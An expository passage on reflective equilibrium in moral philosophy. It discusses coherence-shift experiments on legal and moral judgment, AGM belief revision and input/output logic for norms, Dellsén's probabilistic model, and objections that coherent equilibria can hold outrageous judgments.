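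The information about Smith's character bears directly on his motive. On the other five points, the average rating rose from −0.27 to 0.93 among students who read about the unscrupulous Smith and fell from 0.01 to −0.71 among the other students. Simon et al. (2004) say that all the other inferences shifted, including some that had nothing to do with the manipulated one. This overstates the results for the individual points. The two groups differed reliably on truth, cause and regulation, but Smith's character has some bearing on whether his message is honest and whether he breaks rules. On speech and analogy, which have nothing to do with his character, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

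Holyoak and Simon also tested whether a shift towards coherence in one lawsuit can affect judgments about another. After deciding the Quest case, the same students judged a dispute between the Internet company Infoscience and its employees over the size of their bonus. The contract tied the bonus to what similar local firms paid and to how much of the profit was due to the employees' work. One side compared Infoscience to the local newspaper and the other to the local telephone company, so a student's view of the Quest analogy could affect her view of the bonus.

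Opinions on the analogy in the two cases were correlated (0.45). Smith's character even affected how much credit students gave Infoscience's employees for its profits, a question with no logical connection to him. But a change of one standard deviation in the information about Smith changed this opinion by only an estimated 0.04 standard deviations. Smith's character also did not reliably change the verdict on the bonus. The side that cited the newspaper won with 66% of the students who had read about the unscrupulous Smith and with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size.

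### A network with links in both directions

Holyoak and Simon simulated a single juror with Co3, a variant of Thagard's program ECHO, to show that constraint satisfaction can produce such shifts. The network has one unit for each argument and one for each verdict. Before the juror hears of the case, the arguments have almost no connections with each other. Each is weakly linked to a unit that is always active and represents prior knowledge. These links have weights of 0.01 or −0.01, except for the argument for regulating the Internet, which has a weight of −0.02 because this juror dislikes regulation slightly more than anything else.

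Reading the case adds much stronger links. Each argument gets a link of 0.10 to the verdict it supports and a link of −0.10 to the argument that opposes it, and a link of −0.20 connects the two verdicts. When the network settles, the verdict for Smith has an activation of 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. The juror accepts all of Smith's arguments and rejects all of Quest's. Her slight dislike of regulation is enough to produce this outcome, although the program updates units partly at random and sometimes reaches the opposite verdict.

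The shift occurs because every link works in both directions. Arguments activate a verdict and the verdict activates its arguments, so they strengthen each other with each round of updating. With a decay rate of 0.05, an argument with a link of 0.01 to prior knowledge settles at an activation of about 0.17 before the case, and one with a link of −0.01 settles at about −0.17. If both arguments support Smith and he wins, they end at about 0.78 and 0.76. The juror then finds an argument she initially doubted almost as convincing as one she initially believed. If activation flowed only from arguments to verdicts, she could still reach a verdict, but her opinion of the arguments would change only through the links between rival arguments.

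Holyoak and Simon present the simulation as a demonstration that the mechanism is sufficient to produce such shifts, and they did not try to match its output to their data. They chose the connections by hand and made the links that represent the case ten times as strong as those that represent prior knowledge, so a large shift was almost certain. The students shifted less than the simulation, and their average ratings after the verdict were about 1.5 on a scale that extends to 5.

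### Rival explanations

Bayesian updating also lets support flow in both directions, since rain is a reason to expect a wet lawn and a wet lawn is evidence of rain. A juror who learns that Smith has libelled other companies can reasonably become more suspicious of his message. But in a Bayesian account, opinions change only in response to relevant information, and a person's own verdict is not new evidence about whether the Internet resembles a newspaper. If jurors' opinions on the six points are independent and they simply weigh them, their verdicts will correlate with their opinions on each point, but those opinions will remain uncorrelated with one another. In the first experiment, however, the correlation between opinions on the analogy and on the cause of Quest's collapse went from −0.30 to 0.53.

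A Bayesian can reply that reading the case reveals real connections between the issues. For example, a well-founded message suggests that the management was at fault. This explains why opinions on truth and cause move together, but not why opinions on the analogy move with them. A more general reply is that students distrust everything an unscrupulous man says. Holyoak and Simon compared this *credibility* account with their own by fitting models of which factors influence which to the data. On a fit index where 1 is perfect, their final model scored 0.98 and the best of three credibility models scored 0.85.

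That comparison overstates the coherence model's advantage, because Holyoak and Simon improved the model after seeing the data by adding a connection between truth and cause. Without this connection, its score is 0.90, only slightly better than 0.85. Their model also has influence running from Smith's motive to the verdict, and from the verdict to the other points. Someone who decided on the basis of Smith's character and then rationalized her decision would show the same pattern. The comparison therefore counts against the credibility account but does not rule out Festinger's.

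Motivated reasoning, in which people see the evidence as they want to see it, may also play a part. The students had no stake in the dispute, and *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories* reports similar shifts among participants with different attitudes, so a wish for one side to win probably doesn't explain the results. A wish to feel that one has decided well might explain them. This explanation is hard to separate from constraint satisfaction, because a modeller can add such a wish to the network as another element that favours a coherent position.

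*Order effects.* If the side that speaks first is more persuasive on every point, opinions on those points will correlate even if the verdict has no influence on them. Holyoak and Simon had half the students read Quest's arguments first and half read Smith's. This prevents order from favouring one side overall, but each student could still be swayed on every point by the side they read first. The third experiment is less vulnerable to this problem, since Holyoak and Simon varied Smith's character separately from the order of the arguments, and his character still changed opinions on points other than his motive.

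None of these alternatives explains all the results alone, but several could contribute at once. There is strong evidence that opinions move towards the verdict, but weaker evidence that a network like Co3 describes how they do so.

### A single counterexample

The students in Quest v. Smith had no firm opinions at the outset, so almost everything could shift. In ethics, people often have a judgment that they are quite unwilling to give up. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, asked how such a judgment affects people's belief in a general principle that contradicts it. Their principle was that in life or death situations one should "always take whatever means necessary to save the most lives", which most people accept. The contrary judgment was about *Transplant*, a case in which someone could kill one person and use his organs to save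 five dying patients. Nearly everyone thinks killing him would be wrong.

Horne and colleagues asked 195 people online to judge several short stories. The last story was Transplant for one group and a story with no moral content for the other. Everyone then rated the principle on a sliding scale without numbers, along with unrelated statements that disguised the experiment's purpose. About six hours later, 67 people returned and rated the principle again. Among those who returned, the Transplant group had initially rated the principle 0.79 standard deviations lower than the control group did. After six hours, the difference was 0.59 standard deviations, and the Transplant group's ratings had not reliably changed.

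The delay matters because an emotional reaction to an unpleasant story and a wish to look consistent to the experimenter should both fade within hours. About two thirds of the participants did not return, but their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. Horne and Powell had found a similar drop in a 2013 study with another colleague, in which people considered the case of the large man on the bridge.

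It is less clear that a network of constraints produced the drop. Because the principle contains the word "always", anyone who rejects the transplant and notices the conflict has a purely logical reason to reject the principle too. The Transplant group may also have understood the words differently. Someone in the control group may not have thought of killing a patient for his organs when she endorsed "whatever means necessary". If so, reading Transplant would show her what the principle's words imply rather than change her mind about the principle she had accepted. Philosophers use counterexamples for this purpose, so the result is still relevant to reflective equilibrium, but it is only weak evidence for constraint satisfaction in particular.

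The experiment shows that principles can give way to judgments without any prompting. The agent in the optimization model instead adopted the principle s4 and reversed her judgment about the switch. A constraint network can produce either result, depending on how strongly it favours each judgment. Holyoak and Simon observed that facts firmly established from the start tend to function as premises, and the verdict on Transplant seems firm enough to do so.

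In 2016, Holyoak and Derek Powell proposed a general theory called *deontological coherence*. "Deontological" refers to rights and duties rather than consequences. On their view, people's beliefs about rights and duties belong to the same network as their other beliefs, so opposing considerations can outweigh a duty, but the duty still counts. In *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction*, Holyoak and Powell (2019) add that emotions interact with beliefs, values and principles in the same way, partly outside awareness. They offer this as an alternative to the view that emotion is the primary cause of moral judgment.

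The theory explains why people are neither strict rule-followers nor strict utilitarians, and why people who disagree about values so often disagree about facts too. But it is hard to refute because it lets principles change judgments, judgments change principles, and emotions change both, so almost any pattern of opinions fits some choice of weights. A convincing test would estimate the weights from one set of moral questions and use them to predict how the same people revise their answers to another.

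### Mutual adjustment that nobody notices

Coherence shifts resemble the mutual adjustment that Goodman recommended, since people's conclusions influence their view of the reasons, as well as the reverse. The experiments are encouraging for anyone who thinks that reflective equilibrium refines ordinary thinking.

But reflective equilibrium also requires a person to know what she has changed and why, and the students misremembered where they had started. In the third experiment, Holyoak and Simon asked them to recall their original ratings about half an hour after giving them. Students who had decided for Smith recalled an average rating of −0.81 on the five points other than motive, when their actual average had been −0.34. Those who had decided for Quest recalled an average of 0.16, when it had been −0.10. The best single predictor of what a student remembered was her latest opinion, which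 predicted it better than the opinion she was trying to recall.

This matters for any method that tries to stay faithful to a person's initial judgments. If she relied on her memory of them, she would seem more faithful than she was, because the remembered judgments would already have moved towards her conclusion. Writing them down at the start avoids this error, but it does not stop her judgments from shifting while she thinks.

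The shift also makes it hard to judge how strong one's reasons are. A student who reviews her verdict for Smith may find six good arguments for it. Some of them seem good partly because she has decided for Smith, so she counts the verdict's influence as further support for it. Daniels's independence constraint forbids this kind of double counting when background theories support a principle, but a person cannot apply the constraint to an influence she hasn't noticed.

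A person's confidence doesn't show whether her equilibrium rests on good reasons. Of the 48 students in the first experiment, 36 were highly confident, including at least ten on each side of the same case. If a small difference in initial opinion can change the verdict, as it did in the simulation, a student who felt sure of her verdict might have felt equally sure of the opposite one. How she rated each argument before she knew which side it favoured would be better evidence.

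## Revising principles and norms by minimal change

Holyoak and Simon's students changed their view of the evidence without noticing, whereas the logic of belief revision describes an agent who knows that one of her beliefs has to go and must decide what else to give up with it. She aims for *minimal change*, keeping as many of her beliefs as she can. The standard theory comes from Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's *On the logic of theory change* (1985) and is known as AGM, after their initials.

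### Repealing a rule that nobody wrote

The theory grew partly out of a legal problem that Alchourrón and Makinson (1981) studied in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*. A legislature can easily repeal a rule that appears in its code, but a rule that follows from other rules is harder to remove.

*Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one rule makes Brasília the capital of Brazil and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. A later rule puts the administration in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with each old rule alone, but the old rules together imply that the administration must be in Brasília. Lawyers can restore consistency by dropping the first rule, the second or both, and the new rule does not determine which.

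Lawyers have criteria for such conflicts. Higher law prevails over lower, later over earlier, and specific over general, but the last two criteria can favor different rules. In an example from Maranhão and colleagues, a new statute lets companies exploit the margins of the roads they run, while an older rule lets electricity companies use road margins for their lines. The road companies' rule is later, but the electricity companies' rule is arguably more specific.

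### Expansion, contraction and revision

In AGM, an agent's *belief set* K contains every sentence that follows from it, including compounds such as "s1 or s2". No real person believes so much. The philosopher Isaac Levi, whose work in the 1970s shaped the field, therefore took a belief set to contain what a person's beliefs oblige her to accept, whether or not she has thought of it. If Cn(X) is the set of all consequences of X, the agent can change K in three ways:

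- *Expansion* adds a sentence p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- *Contraction*, K ÷ p, removes p and enough other sentences that the rest no longer implies p.
- *Revision*, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

The *Levi identity* defines revision by the other two operations:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ not-p) + p.

The agent first makes room for p by giving up its negation, and then adds p. Contraction has to satisfy six basic postulates.

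| Postulate | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ p contains all its own consequences |
| Success | K ÷ p does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth |
| Inclusion | K ÷ p contains nothing that was not in K |
| Vacuity | If K does not contain p, nothing changes |
| Extensionality | Removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result |
| Recovery | Adding p back to K ÷ p restores everything in K |

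The postulates for revision are similar. K ∗ p must contain p, for example, and must be consistent unless p itself is contradictory.

Alchourrón and colleagues also described a way to carry out a contraction, called *partial meet contraction*. The agent finds every subset of K that does not imply p but would imply it if any other sentence from K were added. She selects the best of these subsets and keeps only the sentences that appear in every subset she selected. An operation on belief sets satisfies the six postulates exactly when it is a partial meet contraction.

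### What survives when the principle goes

Suppose an agent believes the trolley principle s4, and therefore also s1, not-s2 and s3. She then becomes convinced of s2, that the bystander may divert the trolley. She must give up s4, because it implies not-s2. Her judgments about the judge (s1) and the bridge (s3) don't conflict with s2, so she may keep both, and minimal change seems to require that she does.

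The postulates do not require the agent to keep s1 and s3 when she accepts s2. Four complete positions contain s2, because s1 and s3 can each be accepted or rejected. She may select any non-empty set of these positions and believe whatever its members have in common, which gives 15 possible results. If she selects all four, she believes only s2 and its consequences and has no view on s1 or s3. If she selects only the position that contains both, she keeps both. But she may also select only the position that rejects both, and then learning that a bystander may divert a trolley leads her to conclude that a judge may frame an innocent person.

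This strange result is possible because her old belief set contained "not-s1 or not-s2", which she believed only because she believed not-s2. If she gives up not-s2 but keeps this disjunction, adding s2 commits her to not-s1. In AGM, this is no greater a change than keeping s1, because belief sets are compared by whether one contains the other, not by how sensible their members are.

Gärdenfors therefore ranked beliefs by *epistemic entrenchment*, which reflects how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. The agent gives up less entrenched beliefs more readily. If p implies q, then p is at most as entrenched as q, and a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched conjunct. When the agent removes p, she keeps another belief q if "p or q" is more entrenched than p. So if s1 is more entrenched than not-s2, she always keeps s1 when she removes not-s2. Contraction by entrenchment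 is equivalent to partial meet contraction in which the agent selects subsets by a consistent ranking.

### Beliefs with and without support of their own

Suppose the agent accepted s1 and s3 only because she had deduced them from s4. It then seems odd to keep them when she gives up s4. A *belief base* can represent this dependence because it contains only the sentences she holds independently. She revises the base and then works out its consequences. If her base is {s4}, its only subset that does not imply not-s2 is the empty set, so her revised base is {s2} and she loses both s1 and s3. If her base is {s1, s3, s4}, she keeps both. The two bases have the same consequences before the revision but different ones after it.

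The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives a political example. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob no longer does.

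On the *foundations* view of belief revision, a person should give up a belief when she loses her reasons for it. On the *coherence* view, she may keep it until she has a reason to reject it. Researchers usually link belief bases with the first view and belief sets with the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects this pairing, since few coherentists think that "either Paris or Rome is the capital of France" supports anything if a person believes it only because she believes that Paris is the capital. This seems right, because a belief set contains every consequence of the agent's beliefs and does not distinguish a judgment that supports a principle from a compound statement that she could derive from anything.

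In *Belief revision and epistemology*, Pollock and Gillies (2000) object to any theory that considers only a person's beliefs and the logical relations between them. They argue that a proper account must also include the person's arguments for those beliefs and allow new information to defeat those arguments.

In reflective equilibrium, the origin of a judgment matters a great deal. Rawls's 1951 procedure excluded judgments that a person reached by consciously applying a principle. By that test, an agent whose base is {s4} never had a considered judgment about the judge, so she loses nothing she should have tried to save. An agent who reached that judgment directly would have s1 in her base.

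### The dispute over recovery

Recovery is the most controversial of the postulates. Suppose the agent who believes s4 suspends judgment about not-s2, so she also has to give up s4. Later she decides that the bystander may not divert the trolley, because the railway has forbidden strangers to touch its switches. Although this reason has nothing to do with s4, Recovery requires her to believe s4 again. Her contracted belief set still contained "if not-s2, then s4", which she had believed only because she believed s4.

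In a similar example from the literature, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells her that the book is a novel, so she no longer believes that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery then requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter.

Other cases favour Recovery. A person who stops believing that she has a dollar in her pocket, and then believes it again, seems to end up with the beliefs she started with. Recovery also expresses the idea that contraction should remove as little as possible, and its replacements have their own problems. *Severe withdrawal*, a stricter kind of contraction without Recovery, makes unrelated beliefs depend on each other. If a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least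 one of these beliefs that she cannot give up without also giving up the other. Belief bases avoid Recovery more naturally. An agent with the base {s4} who gives up not-s2 and later restores it ends up with {not-s2}, without s4.

The dispute over Recovery makes no difference to revision. The sentences that Recovery protects here have the form "if not-s2, then ...", and s2 implies all of them, so the agent gets them back when she adds s2, whether or not she kept them. Maranhão and colleagues report that, in general, the Levi identity yields the same class of basic revisions with or without Recovery. The postulate matters only to someone who gives up a belief without accepting its negation. Critics continue to question other principles, and Pearson (2025), in *Belief revision revised*, presents a new counterexample to one of them.

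### Why rules need their own logic

A person may regard s4 as a belief that is true or false. But a hospital's rule that visitors must leave by eight is neither true nor false, only in force or not, so one can't define what follows from it as whatever must be true if it is true. Conflicting rules can also remain in force together, whereas a belief set that contains a contradiction contains every sentence.

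Treating rules as beliefs can even produce false facts. Consider two rules:

1. If diverting a trolley would kill someone, do not divert it.
2. If five people will otherwise die, divert the trolley.

Read as ordinary "if ... then" sentences, the norms jointly imply that a trolley never threatens five people when diverting it would kill someone, which no set of norms can guarantee.

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed *input/output logic* for such cases. A rule is a pair (a, x), which means that x is required in situation a. In the simplest version, one finds what a set of rules R requires in situation a in three steps:

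1. Work out everything that follows from a.
2. Collect the requirements of all rules whose conditions are among these consequences.
3. Add whatever follows from those requirements.

In symbols, out₁(R, a) = Cn(R(Cn(a))). This definition does not allow inferences from a requirement back to the facts, so the two trolley rules no longer imply that hard cases never arise. They conflict only in a situation that meets the conditions of both rules. A stronger version, *basic output*, adds reasoning by cases, so that x is required if it would be required under each of two possibilities, at least one of which must hold. Another, *reusable output*, treats requirements as further inputs that can trigger more rules.

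Maranhão and colleagues use this logic to analyse a dispute about mobile phones. Police with a search warrant may examine property, but they may not read communications without an interception order. A stored text message is arguably both property and communication, so the rules conflict only when the police have a warrant but no interception order. The German Constitutional Court treated stored call data like information in a physical document. A Brazilian court counted WhatsApp messages as communication in 2014 and as stored data in 2016. The US Supreme Court, in *Riley v. California* (2014), made an exception for the digital content of phones. Changing either a definition or a rule can thus remove the conflict. The logic identifies these options but does not determine which to adopt.

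### Making an exception to a principle

Boella, Pigozzi and van der Torre restated the AGM postulates for sets of rules. According to Maranhão and colleagues, the three found that Recovery can hold together with the first four contraction postulates for basic output, but not for the simplest version or for reusable output.

The trolley principle, s4, shows why. It can be written as the rule (k, l), which means that if saving the five requires killing someone, the agent must let the five die. The agent now wants to permit diverting the trolley. If w means that the killing consists in diverting a trolley, she must remove the rule (k and w, l). She must also remove (k, l), because it implies (k and w, l). But she can keep (k and not-w, l), which still covers the judge and bridge cases.

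Suppose she changes her mind and puts (k and w, l) back. With basic output, her two narrower rules together imply the original principle, because one or the other applies whether or not w is true. With the simplest output they don't, because neither rule applies if she knows only that saving the five requires killing someone, and not how. Keeping other rules would not have helped, because any set that lets her recover the principle must require l given k alone. Such a set would also have applied to the switch, so she could not have kept all of it. Recovery is therefore hard to defend as a general demand of rationality, since it depends on whether the logic of rules includes reasoning by cases.

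Stolpe defined *derogation*, the removal of a norm, as a partial meet contraction on sets of norms. He defined amendment through the Levi identity, as derogating the contrary norm and then adding the new one. He showed that amendment in turn determines derogation, because a derogated code consists of what the original code has in common with the code amended to the contrary. Boella and colleagues proved that their revision of rules, like the revision of beliefs, does not require the Recovery postulate.

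Keeping (k and not-w, l) is an example of what Maranhão calls *refinement*, which replaces a rule with a weaker version that has an exception. It resembles the teacher's narrowing of her rule about inborn traits, and it lets the agent keep all her verdicts. In the optimization model, she could adopt such a qualified principle only if the modeller had put it in the sentence pool. But she could make an exception for every awkward case until her principle was only a list of verdicts, and minimal change gives her no reason to stop sooner. Rawls saw no gain in having a separate principle for each case.

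### Does the order of revisions matter?

AGM revision always accepts the newest sentence, so an agent who accepts s4 and later s2 ends with s2, while the opposite order leaves her with s4. In 2004, Bonevac drew on belief revision theory to argue that reflective equilibrium has the same defect. If the result depends on the order in which a person makes her adjustments, she can reach different equilibria without making a mistake, and it is hard to see why she should regard the one she reached as justified.

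Order can still matter under *semi-revision*, which removes the priority that AGM gives to new sentences. The agent adds the new sentence to her base and then restores consistency by giving up either the new sentence or old ones, depending on which she values more. Let s6 be the judgment that a person may kill an attacker who is about to murder five people. It contradicts s4 but not s2. Suppose she holds s6 most firmly, then s4, then s2.

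| Order in which she considers the sentences | What happens | Final base |
|---|---|---|
| s2, s4, s6 | s4 displaces s2, then s6 displaces s4 | s6 |
| s6, s4, s2 | she rejects s4, then accepts s2 | s2, s6 |

Her judgments are as firm in the first case as in the second, and there are no ties. In the first, she has given up her judgment about the switch because of a principle that she no longer accepts.

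A defender of reflective equilibrium can reply that this agent reflects badly, because she never reconsiders what she has dropped. If she kept a list of all three sentences and made them all consistent at once, she would have two maximal consistent subsets to choose from, {s2, s6} and {s4}. The first contains the judgment she holds most firmly, and the order in which she met the sentences would no longer matter. The optimization model is similar in that it measures faithfulness against all the initial commitments at every step.

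This reply answers the version of the objection in which a person forgets her earlier judgments. People do forget them, as the students who misremembered their ratings did, so the reply works only for someone who keeps a record. It also assumes that the list is complete, but people discover arguments and principles one at a time, and which ones they think of may depend on what they already accept. Even with a complete list, ties can lead from the same starting point to different equilibria, as they did in Freivogel's simulations. A pluralist will accept this variety, but then has to admit that someone's justified view of the switch may depend on what she happened to think of first.

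### Reaching equilibrium without new information

In AGM, an agent changes her beliefs only when she receives a sentence to add or remove. Unlike the optimization model, AGM does not reward systematicity, so an agent whose beliefs are consistent has no reason to look for a principle that unifies them.

Entrenchment comes closest to one. Gärdenfors proposed it partly because laws of nature explain more than single facts do, so when the two conflict, a person should usually give up the fact. But a principle can never be more entrenched than anything it implies. Since s4 implies not-s2, the agent can't hold s4 more firmly than not-s2, however much s4 explains, and if she gives up not-s2 she must give up s4 as well. Its explanatory power can help her keep it only when there is another premise she could give up instead. For instance, if she also believes that diverting the trolley would kill the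 workman, she could drop that belief and keep the principle.

Freivogel (2021), in *Modelling Reflective Equilibrium with Belief Revision Theory*, tried to combine the two theories. He started from the philosopher Erik Olsson's interpretation of semi-revision, in which the agent aims at coherence when she restores consistency. Olsson's account cannot compare the stability of different states, so Freivogel added a way to do this. He used the resulting operations to describe both equilibrium states and the process of reaching them, and showed that these operations satisfy postulates of rational belief change.

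Comparing stability matters because an agent who has learned nothing new needs some reason to move from one consistent state to another. The AGM postulates do not provide that reason. An agent can satisfy all the basic ones and still end up with three separate judgments and no principle that connects them.

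## Probability, truth and whether an equilibrium justifies

Unlike AGM, the achievement function gives an agent with consistent beliefs a reason to look for a better view, but only after someone has chosen its weights. Probability might provide a more principled standard. Dellsén's *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium* uses probability to define the state of equilibrium but leaves open how a person reaches it.

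### The most probable complete view

Dellsén treats judgments and theories as involving different attitudes. A judgment is a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Someone may think it wrong to kill an innocent person and also wrong to kill a mass murderer, but be less sure of the second judgment, so that she would sooner give it up if she had to choose between two otherwise equal theories. A theory is something a person *accepts*, and acceptance is all or nothing. In the philosopher L. J. Cohen's sense, accepting a theory means that she makes it her policy to use it as a premise in a certain context, whether or not she feels it to be true.

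If credence and acceptance are connected by a threshold, so that a person accepts every claim with a credence above, say, 0.75, she may use two claims as premises separately but refuse to use them together. For example, if two independent claims each have a credence of 0.8, their conjunction has a credence of only 0.64. She might also have to accept each of utilitarianism's verdicts while rejecting utilitarianism.

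Dellsén therefore compares whole theories. A theory is *comprehensive*, relative to a person's questions, if for every possible answer to every question it implies either that answer or its negation. In his *Optimality Model*, a person is in reflective equilibrium if she meets two conditions:

- Her credences obey the laws of probability.
- Everything she accepts, or is prepared to accept, follows from a comprehensive theory that is more probable, by her own credences, than any other.

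If the person's questions are whether s1, s2, s3 and s4 are true, the comprehensive theories are the nine consistent complete positions. Suppose she has these credences:

| Judge (s1) | Switch (s2) | Bridge (s3) | Principle (s4) | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | true | 0.32 |
| true | true | true | false | 0.28 |
| true | true | false | false | 0.14 |
| false | true | true | false | 0.08 |
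| false | true | false | false | 0.08 |
| true | false | true | false | 0.04 |
| true | false | false | false | 0.02 |
| false | false | true | false | 0.02 |
| false | false | false | false | 0.02 |

The position with s4 is the most probable, so she accepts s4 and denies that the bystander may divert the trolley. Yet adding up the rows gives her a credence of 0.58 in s2 and only 0.32 in s4, so she accepts a principle she thinks is probably false. Dellsén welcomes this, because philosophers often "bite the bullet" on an implausible verdict for the sake of a theory they find better as a whole. He thinks she should not raise her credence in s4 after accepting it, because she has received no new evidence, and changing her credences without any would expose her to a series of bets she is certain to lose overall.

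What she accepts is always consistent, because it all follows from one possible position, and she is prepared to accept every consequence of that position. The optimization model does not guarantee consistency.

But the position with s4 leads by only 0.04. Dellsén allows a stricter version, in which a person accepts a claim only if the best comprehensive theory is *much* more probable than the best one that denies the claim. Suppose "much" means at least twice as probable. The best position that denies s1 has probability 0.08 and the best that denies s3 has 0.14, so she accepts both judgments. The best position that denies s4 has 0.28, so she suspends judgment about the principle. She suspends judgment about the switch for the same reason. This seems the most sensible response to her credences. In the optimization model, she would gain nothing by suspending judgment about the switch.

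Her questions also affect what she accepts. If she asks only about the switch, there are two comprehensive theories, and she accepts s2, which has a credence of 0.58 against 0.42 for its negation. Now suppose she keeps all four questions and adds s5, the principle against killing one person as a means of saving others. Given s4, she has no idea whether s5 is true, so the position with s4 splits into two with a credence of 0.16 each. Given all three of her judgments, she is 90% sure of s5, so the position with s1, s2, s3 and s5 has a credence of 0.252. That position is now the most probable, so she accepts s2 again and rejects s4, although her credences in the original four sentences have not changed.

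A question unrelated to the trolley cases would split all the positions in the same proportions, so it would change nothing. Perhaps the reversal is what reflection should produce, since she has found a principle that makes sense of her judgments. But the reversal also means that someone who has settled all her credences can still change what she accepts by choosing what else to ask.

### Where the trade-offs are settled

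With the weights first used for the trolley example, the optimization model gives the same result as the credences in the table. Freivogel (2023) notes in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* that an agent could resolve the conflict between s2 and s4 in other ways. In the optimization model, the weights determine how she resolves it.

In Dellsén's model, any preference for systematic theories has to come from the credences. An agent who spread her credences evenly over the nine positions would face a nine-way tie and accept nothing, and the principle s4 would gain nothing from implying three other sentences. Dellsén appeals to Bayesian philosophers of science who argue that, on plausible assumptions about people's credences, simpler and more unified theories are more probable. If they are right, nobody needs to choose a separate weight for systematicity. The model also avoids a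 difficulty with Betz's degrees of justification, which put a principle that implies a lot at an initial disadvantage. In Dellsén's model, all comprehensive theories answer the same questions, so none is favored for saying little.

Some virtues of a theory may have nothing to do with its probability. Beisbart and Brun hold that a moral principle can be worth adopting because it is easy to apply, even if it is less accurate than its rivals. The weighted sum can count this in the principle's favor, while the Optimality Model can do so only if ease of application is a sign of truth.

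The omission of the process matters more. Suppose a person begins with credences of 0.9 in s1, 0.85 in s2, 0.9 in s3 and 0.5 in s4. These are incoherent, because s2 and s4 cannot both be true and their credences add up to more than 1. If she lowers her credence in s4 to 0.15 and leaves the rest alone, her credence in the position with all three judgments is at least 0.65, and she accepts it. If she lowers her credence in s2 to 0.5 instead, her credence is 0.5 in the position with s4 and at most 0.4 in its nearest rival, so she accepts s4. Either change makes her credences coherent. She therefore has to resolve the conflict between principle and judgment before the model applies, although reflective equilibrium is supposed to resolve it. Dellsén hopes that recent work on degrees of incoherence will help here. The weighted sum does settle the conflict, but only by using weights that themselves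 need a defence.

### Coherent nonsense

Neither model prevents a person from reaching equilibrium with appalling beliefs. Credences can obey the laws of probability and still be highest for a monstrous position, just as the consistent racist has a perfect score on the achievement function. Hare and Singer objected in the 1970s that people's moral judgments often come from prejudice, religious education and unexamined dogma. Kelly and McGrath gave the objection its sharpest example in 2010, with a person who firmly judges that people are morally required to kill someone at random now and then. Their argument can be set out as follows:

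1. Someone can hold an outrageous judgment calmly and confidently.
2. She can reach equilibrium without giving it up, by revising her other commitments to fit.
3. If reaching equilibrium is enough for justification, she is then justified in holding it.
4. She is not justified in holding it.
5. So reaching equilibrium is not enough for justification.

Rawls's filters for considered judgments are meant to exclude judgments like the random killer's, but someone who holds such a judgment calmly and confidently can pass them. Daniels pointed out that excluding judgments made in distress may beg a moral question, since anger at an injustice might be a reason to trust a judgment. Kelly and McGrath's filter admits only judgments that a person is already justified in holding. It would exclude the random killer's, but justification would then begin before the search for equilibrium.

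Some defenders of reflective equilibrium want no filter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a permissive view on which intuitions and philosophical theories are all simply opinions, to be brought into equilibrium. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method is more plausible without Rawls's filter and can still lead to reasonable commitments. That is true of people whose other opinions conflict with a bad one, but it does not answer Kelly and McGrath, whose example requires only one person whose other opinions do not conflict with it.

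Background theories are a better answer to the objection that an outrageous judgment can survive in reflective equilibrium. Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett argued in 1980 that a gambler who expects black after a run of red might be in equilibrium with a principle that licenses his expectation. Beisbart and Brun, following Elgin, reply that probability theory is relevant to his judgment, and that he has to give the judgment up if he is justified in accepting the theory. They add that a theory of when intuition, memory or perception is trustworthy can rule out other judgments in the same way. Such theories replace Rawls's filters, and the person can revise them too.

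The appeal to background theories works for the gambler because probability theory has support from outside gambling. For the random killer, the corresponding theory would explain why intuitions like hers are unreliable. She might accept such a theory, for instance if she learned that a cult had taught her the judgment. But on Beisbart and Brun's account, background theories are themselves justified by reflective equilibrium, and she could instead hold one on which cult members see moral truths that others miss. Background theories therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for a bad judgment to survive.

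### Credibility before coherence

Brandt thought the underlying mistake was to confuse credence with credibility. Someone's belief in a claim is not by itself a reason to think it true, and making such beliefs cohere does not supply the reason. Goodman and the philosopher Israel Scheffler had seen the problem in the 1950s. They argued that coherence can raise the credibility of commitments only if they already have some. Elgin developed this into the view that some commitments have an *initial credibility*, which never justifies them by itself. Philosophers call this position *weak foundationalism*.

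Olsson (2005), in *Against Coherence*, starts from an example used by both C. I. Lewis and Laurence BonJour, in which witnesses of doubtful reliability independently agree about a crime. A numerical version shows what the witnesses' initial credibility contributes. Suppose that ten people are equally likely to have committed a robbery, and that each witness names the culprit with probability 0.28 and each of the nine others with probability 0.08. If one witness names Smith, the probability that he did it is 0.28, which is too low to convict him. If two do, it is 0.58, and if three do, it is 0.83, which is nearly high enough.

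If the witnesses guess, each suspect has a probability of 0.1, however many witnesses agree. If the other two copied the one who spoke first, the probability stays at 0.28. Agreement is evidence only if the witnesses are at least somewhat reliable and do not depend on one another.

Beisbart and Brun make independent credibility one of four conditions on an equilibrium state. The others are coherence (including support from background theories), doing justice to the inquirer's epistemic goals, and respect for the input commitments. Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model has measures for these three, although its background theories are fixed. It has no measure of credibility, so its simulations cannot show how often an equilibrium meets all four conditions.

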